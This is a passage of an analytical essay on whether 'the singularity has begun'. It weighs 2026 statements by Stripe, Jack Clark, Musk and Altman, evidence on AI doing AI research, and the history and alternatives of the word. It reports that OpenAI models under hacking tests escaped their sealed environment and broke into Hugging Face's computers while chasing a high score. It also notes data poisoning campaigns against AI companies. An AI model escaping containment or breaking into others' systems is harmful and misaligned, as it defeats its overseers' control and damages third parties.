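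Collison's change of verb matters because people acknowledge facts but can proclaim any starting date they like. In a letter to investors on 19 August, Stripe (2026) wrote, "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the letter the same day. Kahn quotes it as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity", which presents the company's decision as a fact it had discovered.

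The letter calls the term "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked", then says that Stripe had seen a large inflection in long-run trends, such as a huge increase in the rate at which people were founding firms, and decided to take this "phase change" seriously. Inflection and phase change are both older terms, for a change of slope and a change of state. (Sandberg's list also has an inflexion point, but there it is the moment when progress starts to slow, the opposite of what Stripe means.) The letter therefore has the same problem as Hamilton's "mini-singularity events" at Google and Wikipedia, because it explains the new word using one that already covered the case.

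FT Alphaville's *The silicon god delusion* mocks the letter for "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty". That is a little unfair, since Stripe, unlike Musk and Altman, named a trend that other people can check. Stripe told Kahn that incorporations through Atlas, its service for setting up American companies, had more than doubled. Sign-ups to Stripe were up 50 per cent on the year before, its biggest jump on record, and the typical new customer was earning 50 per cent more than the typical new customer of 2025 had at the same stage.

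These are big changes for a company, but small compared with the discontinuities that AI Impacts collected. Doubling within a year puts a service ten years ahead of its trend only if it had been growing by less than about 6.5 per cent a year, and few successful internet services grow so slowly. Atlas may also have taken some of its new customers from rivals, because it handles only a little over a quarter of incorporations in Delaware, the state where many American companies register. The change across the country looks smaller. Kahn cites an analysis of census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025, while larger firms formed at roughly the same rate as before.

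### Clark's lecture to the bankers

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest statement of this view on 17 October 2026, in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. He told an audience of economists, bankers and officials, "The singularity is here." He published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026).

Unlike the others, Clark defined the term. He said that researchers and science-fiction writers had long used "singularity" for a future in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so drastically that people struggle to keep up. He then quoted Vinge's 1993 lecture, but the quoted sentence begins "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", a condition that Clark's own definition leaves out. A large number of AI systems, each about as able as a good scientist, could therefore meet Clark's definition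 without meeting Vinge's condition. Clark says that every human scientist could come to supervise hundreds or thousands of "like-minded experts", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). Those experts would not necessarily be more intelligent than humans.

His evidence comes from the sciences. AI systems have proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, in many cases supplying the central insight. Biologists have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find candidates for new drugs. AI systems can also operate laboratory equipment remotely, which could speed up experiments on materials and batteries. He also said that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

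This evidence does not meet Clark's definition, which requires science as a whole to move much faster. He says "we should expect" that in the coming years. For now, he claims only "the first signs" that AI systems may be capable of science at the frontier. Even if all his examples are sound, they show only that a possible cause of faster science has arrived.

Mathematics has come closest to meeting the definition so far. Earlier in October, OpenAI had put 722 mathematical papers online, all written by a model it had not released. Kahn says the papers addressed more than 370 open problems, and that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs. If most of the proofs are correct, AI has produced results in one field faster than people can read them.

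The lecture also uses other senses. Its title, "Inside the Event Horizon", suggests there is no way back, yet Clark urged governments to use the "small number of years" they have left to prepare. He quoted Vinge's remark that "our models must be discarded", then discussed an economic model in which American output rises from 30.77 trillion dollars to about 44 trillion by 2030. Anthropic's economists treat this scenario as extreme, and Clark called it "singularity-esque". Real growth would be at most about 9.4 per cent a year. At that rate output would double in just under eight years, which is too slow even for Christiano's *slow* takeoff, which requires it to double in four.

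### After the Riemann announcement

The next wave of declarations came after 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI system, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Two days later Musk posted "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted in the headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

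This is the first of Musk's remarks from which we can tell what he means by "the singularity", which is the emergence of superintelligence. The remark is hard to reconcile with his earlier ones. If the singularity is the arrival of superintelligence, and superintelligence arrived in November, then the world had not yet entered the singularity in January. He may have changed his definition, or he may think the singularity begins some time before superintelligence arrives.

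The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. How much this counts against Musk depends on the definition. Good required a machine to surpass people in all *intellectual* activities, which might leave out driving, while superintelligence in the broader sense covers nearly every field. But a proof in one branch of mathematics would not satisfy either definition. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) notes that mathematicians were still checking the proof at the time. A human mathematician had also worked on it with Claude.

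Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, reacted to the same announcement by saying that superintelligence was very close, which implies that it had not arrived. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he argued that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding" than the Riemann hypothesis, so AI could soon automate its own research. This follows only if difficulty is what holds automation back. Wang himself lists other obstacles, including know-how and experiments, and the length of an experiment doesn't depend on how clever the experimenter is. Proofs are also unusual in that other people can check them line by line, whereas a poor choice of research question may become apparent only after months of work.

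In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, published on 28 November, Bauschard (2026) lists that week's claims. They included the Riemann announcement and rival proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI of a 47-year-old conjecture about the difficulty of computation, posted five hours apart. He asks whether this is what the beginning of the singularity looks like. It could be by Clark's definition, but by Good's these impressive results are the wrong kind of evidence, because none of them is a better machine designed by a machine.

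### Who disagreed, and about what?

Marcus complained in his reply to Altman and Musk that, as far as he knew, "none of them has actually defined what they mean". This was fair at the time, though Clark defined his sense a few months later. Marcus then tried several definitions and found that none was satisfied. He found that there is no age of abundance, that people have not merged with machines, and that they can still see some way into the future. He also found that AI falls short of Good's ultraintelligent machine. For a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, he had listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and by his count current AI could do no more than two.

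His test against Good's definition is the most convincing of these. He also points out that employers have been rehiring people after boasting that AI had let them cut staff, but this is weak evidence, since no common meaning of "singularity" requires unemployment. He writes that we are not there "no matter how you slice it", but he does not consider whether we are there in the sense of accelerating change, the meaning that best fits Altman's remark.

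Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's claim, and Shivam reports their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the threshold had not been met and that he doubted Altman believed it had. As evidence, he cited Altman's statement only a month earlier that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This is a good argument if "singularity" means that AI has taken over the research that improves AI. But it doesn't count against a claim about an exponential curve, which Altman could make whether people or AI were doing the research.

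Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, answered that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Altman could agree with him about every fact of AI progress and still give the opposite answer, so by the standard used earlier, they use the word in different senses and have not been shown to disagree about the world. Bostrom compared the moment to a fall into a black hole. He also said that current systems showed only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because they do not keep learning from experience. The Week reports that he compared them to a brilliant and well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

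Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected that AI systems "do not want anything", and that any purpose they display comes from the people who set their objectives. He may be right, but Good's machine could design its successor because somebody told it to, without wanting anything itself.

James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, was the only person Shivam quotes who agreed with Altman. He cited an incident earlier in July, when OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped their sealed test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To Barrat, this showed that AI had "slipped from our control". Marcus said of the same incident that a person had started the test, and that a physical barrier or OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher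 at Cambridge, said that the models had kept to the aim they were given, to get a high score.

Barrat gives evidence of a loss of control, at least for some days. But people also lose control of forest fires and epidemics, which don't involve intelligence. The break-in supports his conclusion only if "singularity" means a process that people can't control, and even then one contained incident falls far short of a lasting loss of control.

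Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, is often listed among the sceptics. The Week says he dismissed talk of the singularity and of AI gaining consciousness as speculative and "made up". According to *黄仁勋再批AI已拥有自主意识论* (宪瑞, 2026), a Chinese report of his Axios interview, the claim he called invented was that AI had become conscious, and he warned more generally against making up science-fiction futures. None of Sandberg's nine senses includes consciousness. Huang had also said in March that human-level AI had effectively been achieved, so he denies less than the summaries suggest.

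Some of the replies overstated how settled the word's meaning is. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) says the term "has a precise meaning", namely the point where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and starts improving itself so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what happens. The article credits this meaning to Vinge's 1993 lecture. But the lecture also allowed for singularities that began with enhanced people and no such machine intelligence, and Sandberg found several different senses in it.

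### How much AI research does AI do?

If the singularity means an intelligence explosion, the best evidence would show whether AI is improving AI. Most of the available figures come from Anthropic, which has published more about this than its rivals but is measuring its own product. According to Shivam's summary of an account Anthropic released in 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase. In a test of speeding up training code from the same account, Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved an average speedup of about 52 times, compared with about four times for a skilled human.

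Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible performance. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic concluded that its models still have much poorer judgement in choosing goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

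In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is remarkable, but it measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If research consisted of tasks done one after another, and the 26 per cent led by Claude took no time while the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 35 per cent faster. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead and can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It could also be smaller, because Claude's part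 does take time.

The same caution applies to Clark's figure of almost ten times as much code. If writing code used to take half of a researcher's time and now takes a tenth as long, the researcher finishes a project about 1.8 times as fast. The other half of the work, which includes deciding what to try and waiting for results, now takes up most of the researcher's time.

Even a large increase in the pace of progress would not show a self-sustaining loop, because it might happen only once. Davidson and colleagues' estimates leave open whether progress would keep accelerating even after full automation.

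Release dates show how easily people can mistake a temporary speedup for such a loop. Shivam, citing Forbes, reports that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, 186 days to reach its next leading model, and 73 days to reach the one after that. Each gap was about 40 per cent of the one before. If that had continued, infinitely many models would have appeared within the next 50 days. Instead, the average gap in 2026 has been roughly 60 days. Release dates are also a poor measure of ability, because companies choose when to give a model a new number.

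METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has a better measure. It estimates the longest task that an AI agent can complete at least half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. This length rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, against about 196 days over the whole period since 2019, so progress on this measure sped up. But later in 2026 both Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which used a stricter success rate, estimated the doubling time at about four months. Those estimates give no sign that the doubling time is still shrinking, as it would in hyperbolic growth. METR also says that its present tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so it could have missed a further acceleration.

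### The answer depends on the definition

The table applies this evidence to different things that a speaker might mean.

| What "the singularity has begun" could mean | The evidence in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI is improving faster than it used to | Yes, by Epoch's index and METR's task lengths, compared with the years before 2024 |
| AI has greatly raised the pace of science | Strong examples in mathematics and some in biology, but no measurement for science as a whole |
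| AI improves AI in a loop that sustains itself | Not shown. AI does a growing share of the research, but people still supervise it and set its goals |
| A mind exists that far outperforms people in nearly every field | No, even if the Riemann proof is correct |
| Nobody can forecast human affairs any more | Not shown, and several of the speakers make dated forecasts |
| Society has changed to a new form of organisation | Not yet. Stripe's figures show many more new firms, but the census data suggest that the growth is mainly in one-person firms |
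| Nobody can stop the process | Disputed, and impossible to confirm at present |

Two people may therefore believe the same things about AI and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun. Counting the experts on each side would mostly measure how many prefer each definition.

Whether something has "begun" also depends on what happens next. Historians can say the First World War began in the summer of 1914 because they know a war followed. If the great powers had settled their quarrel that August, the same events would have been the end of a crisis. Similarly, Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research is the beginning of an intelligence explosion only if an explosion follows, and nobody can know that yet. Marcus could accept every figure from Anthropic and METR and still deny that a singularity has begun, because he doubts there will be one this decade.

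This makes the declarations hard to refute, but it also limits what they can prove. A speaker can support the claim with evidence that AI is improving quickly, which hardly anyone disputes, while listeners take it to mean that machines have started to improve themselves beyond human control. ABC News gave its readers the stronger claim, although the parts of the remark it quoted supported only the weaker one. The technology executive Robert Szczerba, writing about Altman for Forbes, avoided this ambiguity by separating the two claims, so readers can dispute either one. According to The Week's summary, he said that Altman might be right that a "gentler singularity" was already under way, with AI steadily reshaping work and research, but that there was "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle".

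## What does the word do to a debate?

Someone who hears that the singularity has begun may sell shares, change career or join a protest, whether or not the claim is true. If enough people do so, they can change the future they were told about.

### A forecast that can defeat itself

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes a *technological singularity*, a threshold in the development of AI, from a *social singularity*, a break in society that people cause because they expect that threshold. Most accounts treat the two as one event. The social singularity can come first and may prevent the technological one.

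Jedlička criticises recent scenarios in which people gradually lose control as AI takes over work, culture and government. In the two scenarios he examines most closely, all the feedback is positive, so each loss makes the next easier. He objects that people would notice what was happening and some would resist, which is negative feedback.

The process he describes starts with interpretation, because people respond to a situation as they understand it. A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can start a run that makes it fail. How people react to AI will likewise depend partly on what they think is coming, and experts are telling them very different things.

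Beliefs begin to matter politically when people organise around them. Jedlička's example is Marx, who predicted conflict between workers and capitalists. Marxists used his theory to organise workers, other movements organised against them, and the prediction changed the society it described. Jedlička imagines one bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and another of people who have lost jobs or independence to it. Experiences in private life could strengthen both blocs, because some people will grow attached to AI companions while others will resent machines that tell them what to do.

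Institutions can then make the result hard to undo. In 1846, for example, the British Parliament passed an act that settled a long fight between railway companies over track width. Because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions, the same fear might lead to strict laws in one place and a faster race in another.

Jedlička calls the result a social singularity only if these responses are strong enough to redirect AI's development, deployment or governance. Protests and regulatory delays are not enough by themselves. If the responses stop AI from reaching the threshold, the idea of a technological singularity will have been "self-defeating". But people may ignore the warnings or speed AI up, and a failed revolt could leave the companies more powerful.

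Jedlička mentions a case from 2026 that shows how demanding his definition is, though he does not work through it. Opponents of AI have organised data poisoning campaigns, planting misleading material for AI companies to collect so that models trained on it turn out worse. According to Jedlička, they aim to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The campaigners have interpreted AI as a threat and organised against it, so the early steps have happened. It is less clear that they are acting on the expectation of a singularity, since people also oppose AI because of harm it already does. Jedlička says that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, so the last step has not happened, and the campaigns are at most an early sign of a social singularity.

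Responses to real events are harder to classify. A company that tightened its security after July's break-in at Hugging Face would be reacting to a past event, not a forecast. Jedlička mostly defines a social singularity as a response to the *expected* approach of the threshold, but at one point he includes responses to its "actual emergence". On that wider definition, almost any strong enough reaction to AI would count, and the social singularity would not need to come before the technological one.

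A forecast can fail without having caused its own failure. The world did not end on von Foerster's date, and he may have published it to make people act, but families had fewer children for reasons that had little to do with his article. To show that predicting a singularity had prevented it, a historian would need evidence that people changed course because they expected it, and that it would otherwise have happened. Evidence that it would otherwise have happened would be very hard to find.

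Sociologists already call such forecasts self-defeating prophecies, and the point at which responses to them change the course of AI is a kind of tipping point. The word "singularity" adds little here except a parallel with the technological singularity.

### The people who took the name

The people who named themselves after the singularity left a good record of what they did because they expected it. In 1991 Mark Plus, an Extropian, defined a "Singularitarian" as someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The word later came to mean someone who works to bring one about or to make sure it goes well.

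Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* in 2000 and helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence the same year. At first he wanted superintelligence to arrive as soon as possible. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind. He still expected superintelligence, but that expectation now led him to work on how to make AI safe.

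In 2006 Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University. The encyclopedia article *Singularity Summit* lists a summit every year until 2012, in San Francisco, San Jose or New York. Speakers included Hanson, Sandberg, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine.

Kurzweil also helped found Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. It taught people how to use technology to tackle global problems. Another encyclopedia article, *Singularity University*, lists Google, Nokia and Genentech among its early corporate backers. NASA (2009) published a clarification in case readers of an earlier news release thought NASA staff were among the founders.

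Singularity University (2012) announced in December 2012 that it had bought the Summit from the Singularity Institute. The Institute agreed to change its name as part of the sale, according to its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Most of the money went into a separate fund for a team researching safe AI. The following month, the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

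### What did the name gain and cost?

The name seems to have helped the Institute find supporters. By its own account, it spent its first twelve years largely on "movement-building", through the Summit, the website Less Wrong and other programmes. By then it had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them. In *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*, a Less Wrong discussion from before the sale, one participant pointed out that people interested in accelerating change would naturally come across the Institute, and that some of them were clever and comfortable with strange ideas. Another added that the Summit brought in much of the Institute's revenue.

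But the same discussion began with a story about the name harming the Institute. A potential supporter had sent the Institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, apparently without reading the summary, which did not mention accelerating change. A friend of the Institute in Britain never used the word when he talked about the risks of AI, because people he knew thought Kurzweil's version was "a bit mental". Another participant had seen a distinguished academic dismiss the Institute because of its name.

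Explaining the differences between kinds of singularity did not always help. One participant remarked that a sceptic may see such distinctions as "internal doctrinal squabbling" among people who obsess over technology curves.

MIRI (2013) gave milder reasons for the change. It wanted to avoid confusion with Singularity University, and researchers had said in its market research that working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan" could feel awkward. Supporters were blunter in *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, another Less Wrong discussion. One wrote that the word had "pretty much lost its meaning", and another wrote that nearly every journalist they spoke to had confused the Institute with the University.

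All of these stories come from the Institute and its supporters, who did not measure how many people the name put off. One participant in the earlier discussion doubted that a closer look would have persuaded the distinguished academic, since many of the Institute's other premises seemed more far-fetched than the singularity. So the name may have kept people from listening to the Institute more often than it kept them from agreeing with it.

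Yudkowsky eventually stopped using the word too. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist Horgan quotes him as calling it a "suitcase word" with too many incompatible meanings.

### Does it make AI seem inevitable?

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses a history of AI forecasts to argue that people can drop the word and still keep the habits of thought that came with it. It distinguishes strong believers, who think AI will inevitably transform society, from weaker believers, who think this is only likely, and from sceptics.

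Their history starts long before Ulam's memoir. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration", based on how quickly coal production was doubling. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Vinge was also confident in 1983, when he wrote that nobody could yet predict the technical process leading to the singularity, but that this did not matter. In 1993 he added that superhuman machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Kurzweil goes further, arguing that although each technology eventually levels off, another then takes over on a steeper curve, so progress as a whole stays exponential. This makes his forecast hard to refute, because he can treat any slowdown as the end of one technology and the beginning of the next.

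Fisher and Severini argue that more cautious writers adopted some of this confidence without noticing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead. About 68 per cent of the experts came from conferences that the pollsters had run. Only 31 per cent of the people asked in the more recent survey replied, and Fisher and Severini suspect that many of them already believed in something like the singularity.

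That is a good reason to distrust the dates in the surveys, but it doesn't show that the experts took them from Vinge or Kurzweil. Sceptics have also made wrong forecasts. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who models growth with curves that level off, predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising.

The belief that AI is inevitable can help make it so. A company that expects its rivals to build superintelligence anyway may see little benefit in holding back and a great risk in coming second. Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

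This is the opposite of the effect that Jedlička hopes to explain, although both start from the same expectation. People who think a singularity is coming but avoidable have a reason to stop it, while those who think it is unavoidable have a reason to get there first, or at least to prepare. The way people use the word can favour the second view. Someone who asks what life will be like "after the Singularity", with "the" and a capital S, has already assumed that there will be one.

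### Is it a religious idea?

Talk of an inevitable transformation sounds religious to many critics. Some Christians believe in the Rapture, when, near the end of the world, the faithful will rise to heaven and everyone else will stay behind. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", and two other novelists, Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross, used *The Rapture of the Nerds* as a title. Horgan quoted MacLeod's phrase in a 2008 article that called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one.

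The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil best. He has called the singularity our "destiny", and he answered "Not yet" when the makers of a documentary asked him whether God exists. He expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it fills the universe.

Philosophers have made the charge too. In the volume Eden co-edited, Diane Proudfoot compared the idea to a religious one, and Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello called belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning it rests on faith rather than evidence or argument.

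One objection is about why people believe in the singularity. Horgan had called it an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy and asked Yudkowsky why this was wrong. Yudkowsky replied, "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." He argued that whether self-improvement led to an explosion or fizzled out would depend on facts about algorithms, not on what anyone hoped for.

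Suppose that a third of believers want to escape death, and that the proportion would be the same whether or not an intelligence explosion was possible. The proportion would then not be evidence about whether one is possible. Yudkowsky makes the same point about goblins in a closet. If only foolish people believe in the goblins, that is a poor reason to think the closet is empty, and the right way to find out is to look.

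Even with this reply, motives are still relevant in some cases. Believers who cite experts' confidence as evidence are asking others to trust those experts, so it matters how the experts formed their views and who chose them. The weaknesses of Bostrom's surveys are important for this reason.

The other objection is that believers have no evidence, whatever their motives. Yudkowsky tries to answer it with the example of computer chess. If human engineers could not improve machines beyond the human level, he argues, work on chess programs should have brought diminishing returns once the programs had overtaken people, and it did not. Thorstad draws nearly the opposite lesson, because exponential increases in computing brought only steady gains in rating. They disagree about what the evidence shows, but both try to settle the question with evidence, which people who rely on faith need not do.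 The charge of fideism better fits Kurzweil's claim that the growth of intelligence is the purpose of the universe, because it is hard to imagine an observation that would count against that claim.

### Arguing with the *Terminator*

Eden thinks films have given critics another easy way to dismiss the subject. In the *Terminator* films, a computer system called Skynet sends robots to hunt people. In *The Matrix*, machines farm people to generate electricity. Eden says critics often attack these plots as if they were the serious argument, and sometimes attribute them to writers who had taken care to reject them.

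Those writers mostly worry that machines will be indifferent to us, not malicious. Eden compares superintelligent machines to people who build a motorway through an anthill and destroy the nest without hating the ants. Showing that machines will never hate us therefore does not answer the argument.

Eden supports his complaint with two press articles, from 2014 and 2015, that he says attributed film plots to the wrong people. These articles show that the confusion happens, but not how common it is. Scientists who took the risks seriously also encouraged the confusion. Eden notes that Stephen Hawking and others used films to explain what they meant.

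A different word might not have prevented this. When the Singularity Institute was looking for a new name, one participant in the discussion warned against names that mentioned safety or friendliness, because they too would make people think of Hollywood.

### Does vagueness help?

A vague word can bring together people who would otherwise never meet. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit together, although Kurzweil predicts when AI will arrive from trends in computing and Yudkowsky thinks nobody can predict this. If the organisers had insisted on Yudkowsky's definition, many people who came to hear about Kurzweil's trends might have stayed away and missed Yudkowsky's argument that superintelligence will not turn out well unless people work hard to make it safe.

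People may also need to talk before they can say exactly what they disagree about. In 2009 Eden and his colleagues found it unclear which arguments critics of the singularity were attacking. They organised conference sessions, then invited experts with opposing views to write essays for a single volume and printed a short rebuttal after each one. Eden's three-part definition came out of that work. Demanding a definition at the start might have excluded the people whose disagreements made a better one possible.

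The strongest argument on the other side is that almost no evidence can refute a vague claim. Suppose someone predicts today that the singularity will happen by 2045. If there are no superhuman minds by then but technology is changing faster than ever, the forecaster can say the singularity meant accelerating change. If technology has begun to slow down, the forecaster can say it meant the inflexion point, also on Sandberg's list. Meanwhile, governments and companies may have spent two decades acting on the most dramatic meaning.

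An honest clarification can easily look like this kind of evasion. The AI researcher who criticised Kurzweil's curves might have thought the Singularity Institute was changing the subject when it said it meant something else. But the Institute's summary had left out accelerating change before he objected. The difference is whether the speaker chose a meaning before or after the evidence came in.

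Eden believes the word's ambiguity caused "endless confusion" and helped to discredit the whole debate. The harm is probably greater in public argument than at a conference, where speakers have time to explain the word and listeners can ask questions. Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" without explaining the word, but readers could still buy shares or write to a politician because of the post.

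## Would another word serve better?

Musk's readers might have understood him better if he had used another word, and writers have been proposing replacements since at least the 1990s. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, Brad Templeton (2004) asked his blog's readers for one. Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext, thought the concept was important but the term was a poor choice, because it is wrong for people who know the mathematical meaning and meaningless to everyone else. In mathematics, a function is undefined at a singularity, whereas the change Vinge described would be continuous. Templeton compared it to the origin of language. Nobody who lived before language could have understood an explanation of poetry, but language became good enough for Shakespeare gradually, not at a particular moment.

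"Wrong" is a little strong, because Templeton himself counts a sharp corner in a curve as a singularity, and nothing becomes infinite at a corner. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, defended the name on similar grounds, describing a singularity as a place where "some regularity property is lost". But a continuous change like the origin of language need not have a corner either, so a mathematician could still object, as Walsh did.

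One of Templeton's readers, who signed himself Steve, answered the objection that the word is "meaningless" by saying that people can learn what it means and only need a label they can pronounce. Most words work like that. Few people who say "gas" know that a Flemish chemist probably took it from the Greek word for chaos, but they have all seen a balloon fill. Nobody can point to a technological singularity, so someone who doesn't understand the metaphor has to work out the meaning from other speakers, who disagree about it.

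### Too many meanings, too many associations

In *Against The Singularity*, the text of a video, Tyler argues that historians already call radical changes "revolutions", as in the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He expects them to call the rise of intelligent machines an "intelligence revolution", and doubts that any credible historian will ever write "the technological singularity". He says the term also has several contradictory meanings, which makes it hard to criticise. He also rejects the defence that "singular" just means unique, because the Second World War and the Moon landings were unique too.

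Tyler may be right about future historians, but they will be writing after the event. English readers mostly learned the phrase "Industrial Revolution" from Arnold Toynbee's lectures, published in 1884, more than a century after the first cotton mills. People who want to discuss an event before it happens can't wait that long for a name. Tyler's complaint about contradictory meanings is stronger, and Yudkowsky's three schools support it.

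In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the journalist George Dvorsky and the novelist Ramez Naam set out to debate whether there would be a singularity and ended up agreeing to use other words. Dvorsky said that nobody expected anything to become infinite, only to rise to something "pretty damned high in fairly short order". Naam answered that in that case they should stop using the term. He also complained that people offer the singularity as the answer to illness, poverty and climate change without explaining how it would help. Dvorsky thought it was time to retire a word that describes what we don't know rather than what we know.

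A magazine had called Naam a "Singularity skeptic", and the word made him and Dvorsky sound like opponents while hiding what they disagreed about. Both thought that people could build machines more intelligent than themselves. Naam thought this would be much harder than enthusiasts believe, and doubted that progress would then be sudden, partly because of the diminishing returns that Thorstad also describes. Dvorsky was undecided about how sudden it would be, but thought that even fairly specialised machines could do great damage quickly.

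In *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, a conversation published by Marcus, the IBM software engineer Grady Booch said that "singularity" was so imprecise, and had so much "emotional and historic baggage", that it was hard to discuss rationally. He then said the same of "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence. If he is right about both, the trouble may come from the subject, in which case any new name would soon acquire baggage too. Marcus's solution was to keep "AGI" and define it. For a bet he had offered Musk, he used a definition approved by two of the people who coined the term. It requires flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's.

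In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) dropped "singularity" on the fourth page. He wrote that people had used it confusedly in many senses, and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He needed only one of the ideas associated with it, so he wrote about an "intelligence explosion" and "machine superintelligence" instead. That choice suits his purpose, but not that of a writer who wants to discuss several of those ideas together.

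Keeping the word also has a drawback. Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter on the intelligence explosion, had to start by explaining what he was *not* claiming, because readers associated "singularity" with several ideas he didn't intend to defend. But a writer who gives up the word can't stop others from using it. Twelve years after Bostrom dropped it, he answered journalists who asked him whether the singularity had arrived.

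### What each replacement keeps and loses

The Australian writer Damien Broderick called the event "the Spike" and used the name as a book title. In *Spike or Swell*, Broderick (1998) said he meant it only as a quick, "media-memorable" synonym for Vinge's term. The name keeps the idea of acceleration, because exponential growth looks like a spike on an ordinary graph, but the same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Bostrom's graph of world output over the last ten thousand years looks like a right angle, so anyone who goes by the shape could say the Spike has already happened.

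Broderick was writing because the meaning of his word, "spike", had already shifted. Another member of a mailing list had used it for an instantaneous change and "swell" for one that was gradual but still fast by historical standards. Broderick explained that he did not expect the change to happen overnight, or even within a year.

Templeton himself suggested the image of a "blind corner", a sharp turn that drivers can't see around until they reach it. This keeps Vinge's idea that the future is hard to foresee, and it fits a continuous change. Templeton admitted that it doesn't convey the acceleration. It also implies that we could slow down, as a driver can, which people who fear a runaway process doubt.

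One commenter, Brian Atkins, objected that Templeton was assuming a slow change. He wrote that after a hard takeoff, people might look back and identify "the period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed", and that "singularity" would then be quite a good name. The best metaphor therefore depends partly on how fast the change happens. Other readers proposed "technological phase change", "tipping point", "the Emergence" and "the point of anthesis" (when a flower opens).

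*Intelligence explosion* is the oldest alternative, and most of these critics prefer it. Tyler's other essay, *The Singularity is Nonsense*, calls Good's phrase far superior, partly because a real explosion also starts with exponential growth and eventually dies down. The phrase still conveys the feedback loop and leaves open whether anyone could foresee what comes next.

But the meaning of "intelligence explosion" varies too. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines it as an AI's rapid improvement from a relatively modest level to a superhuman one. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes it as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. If AI made three years' progress in six months and then stalled, still no better at research than a good scientist,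 that would be an intelligence explosion by GovAI's definition but not by AI Impacts'.

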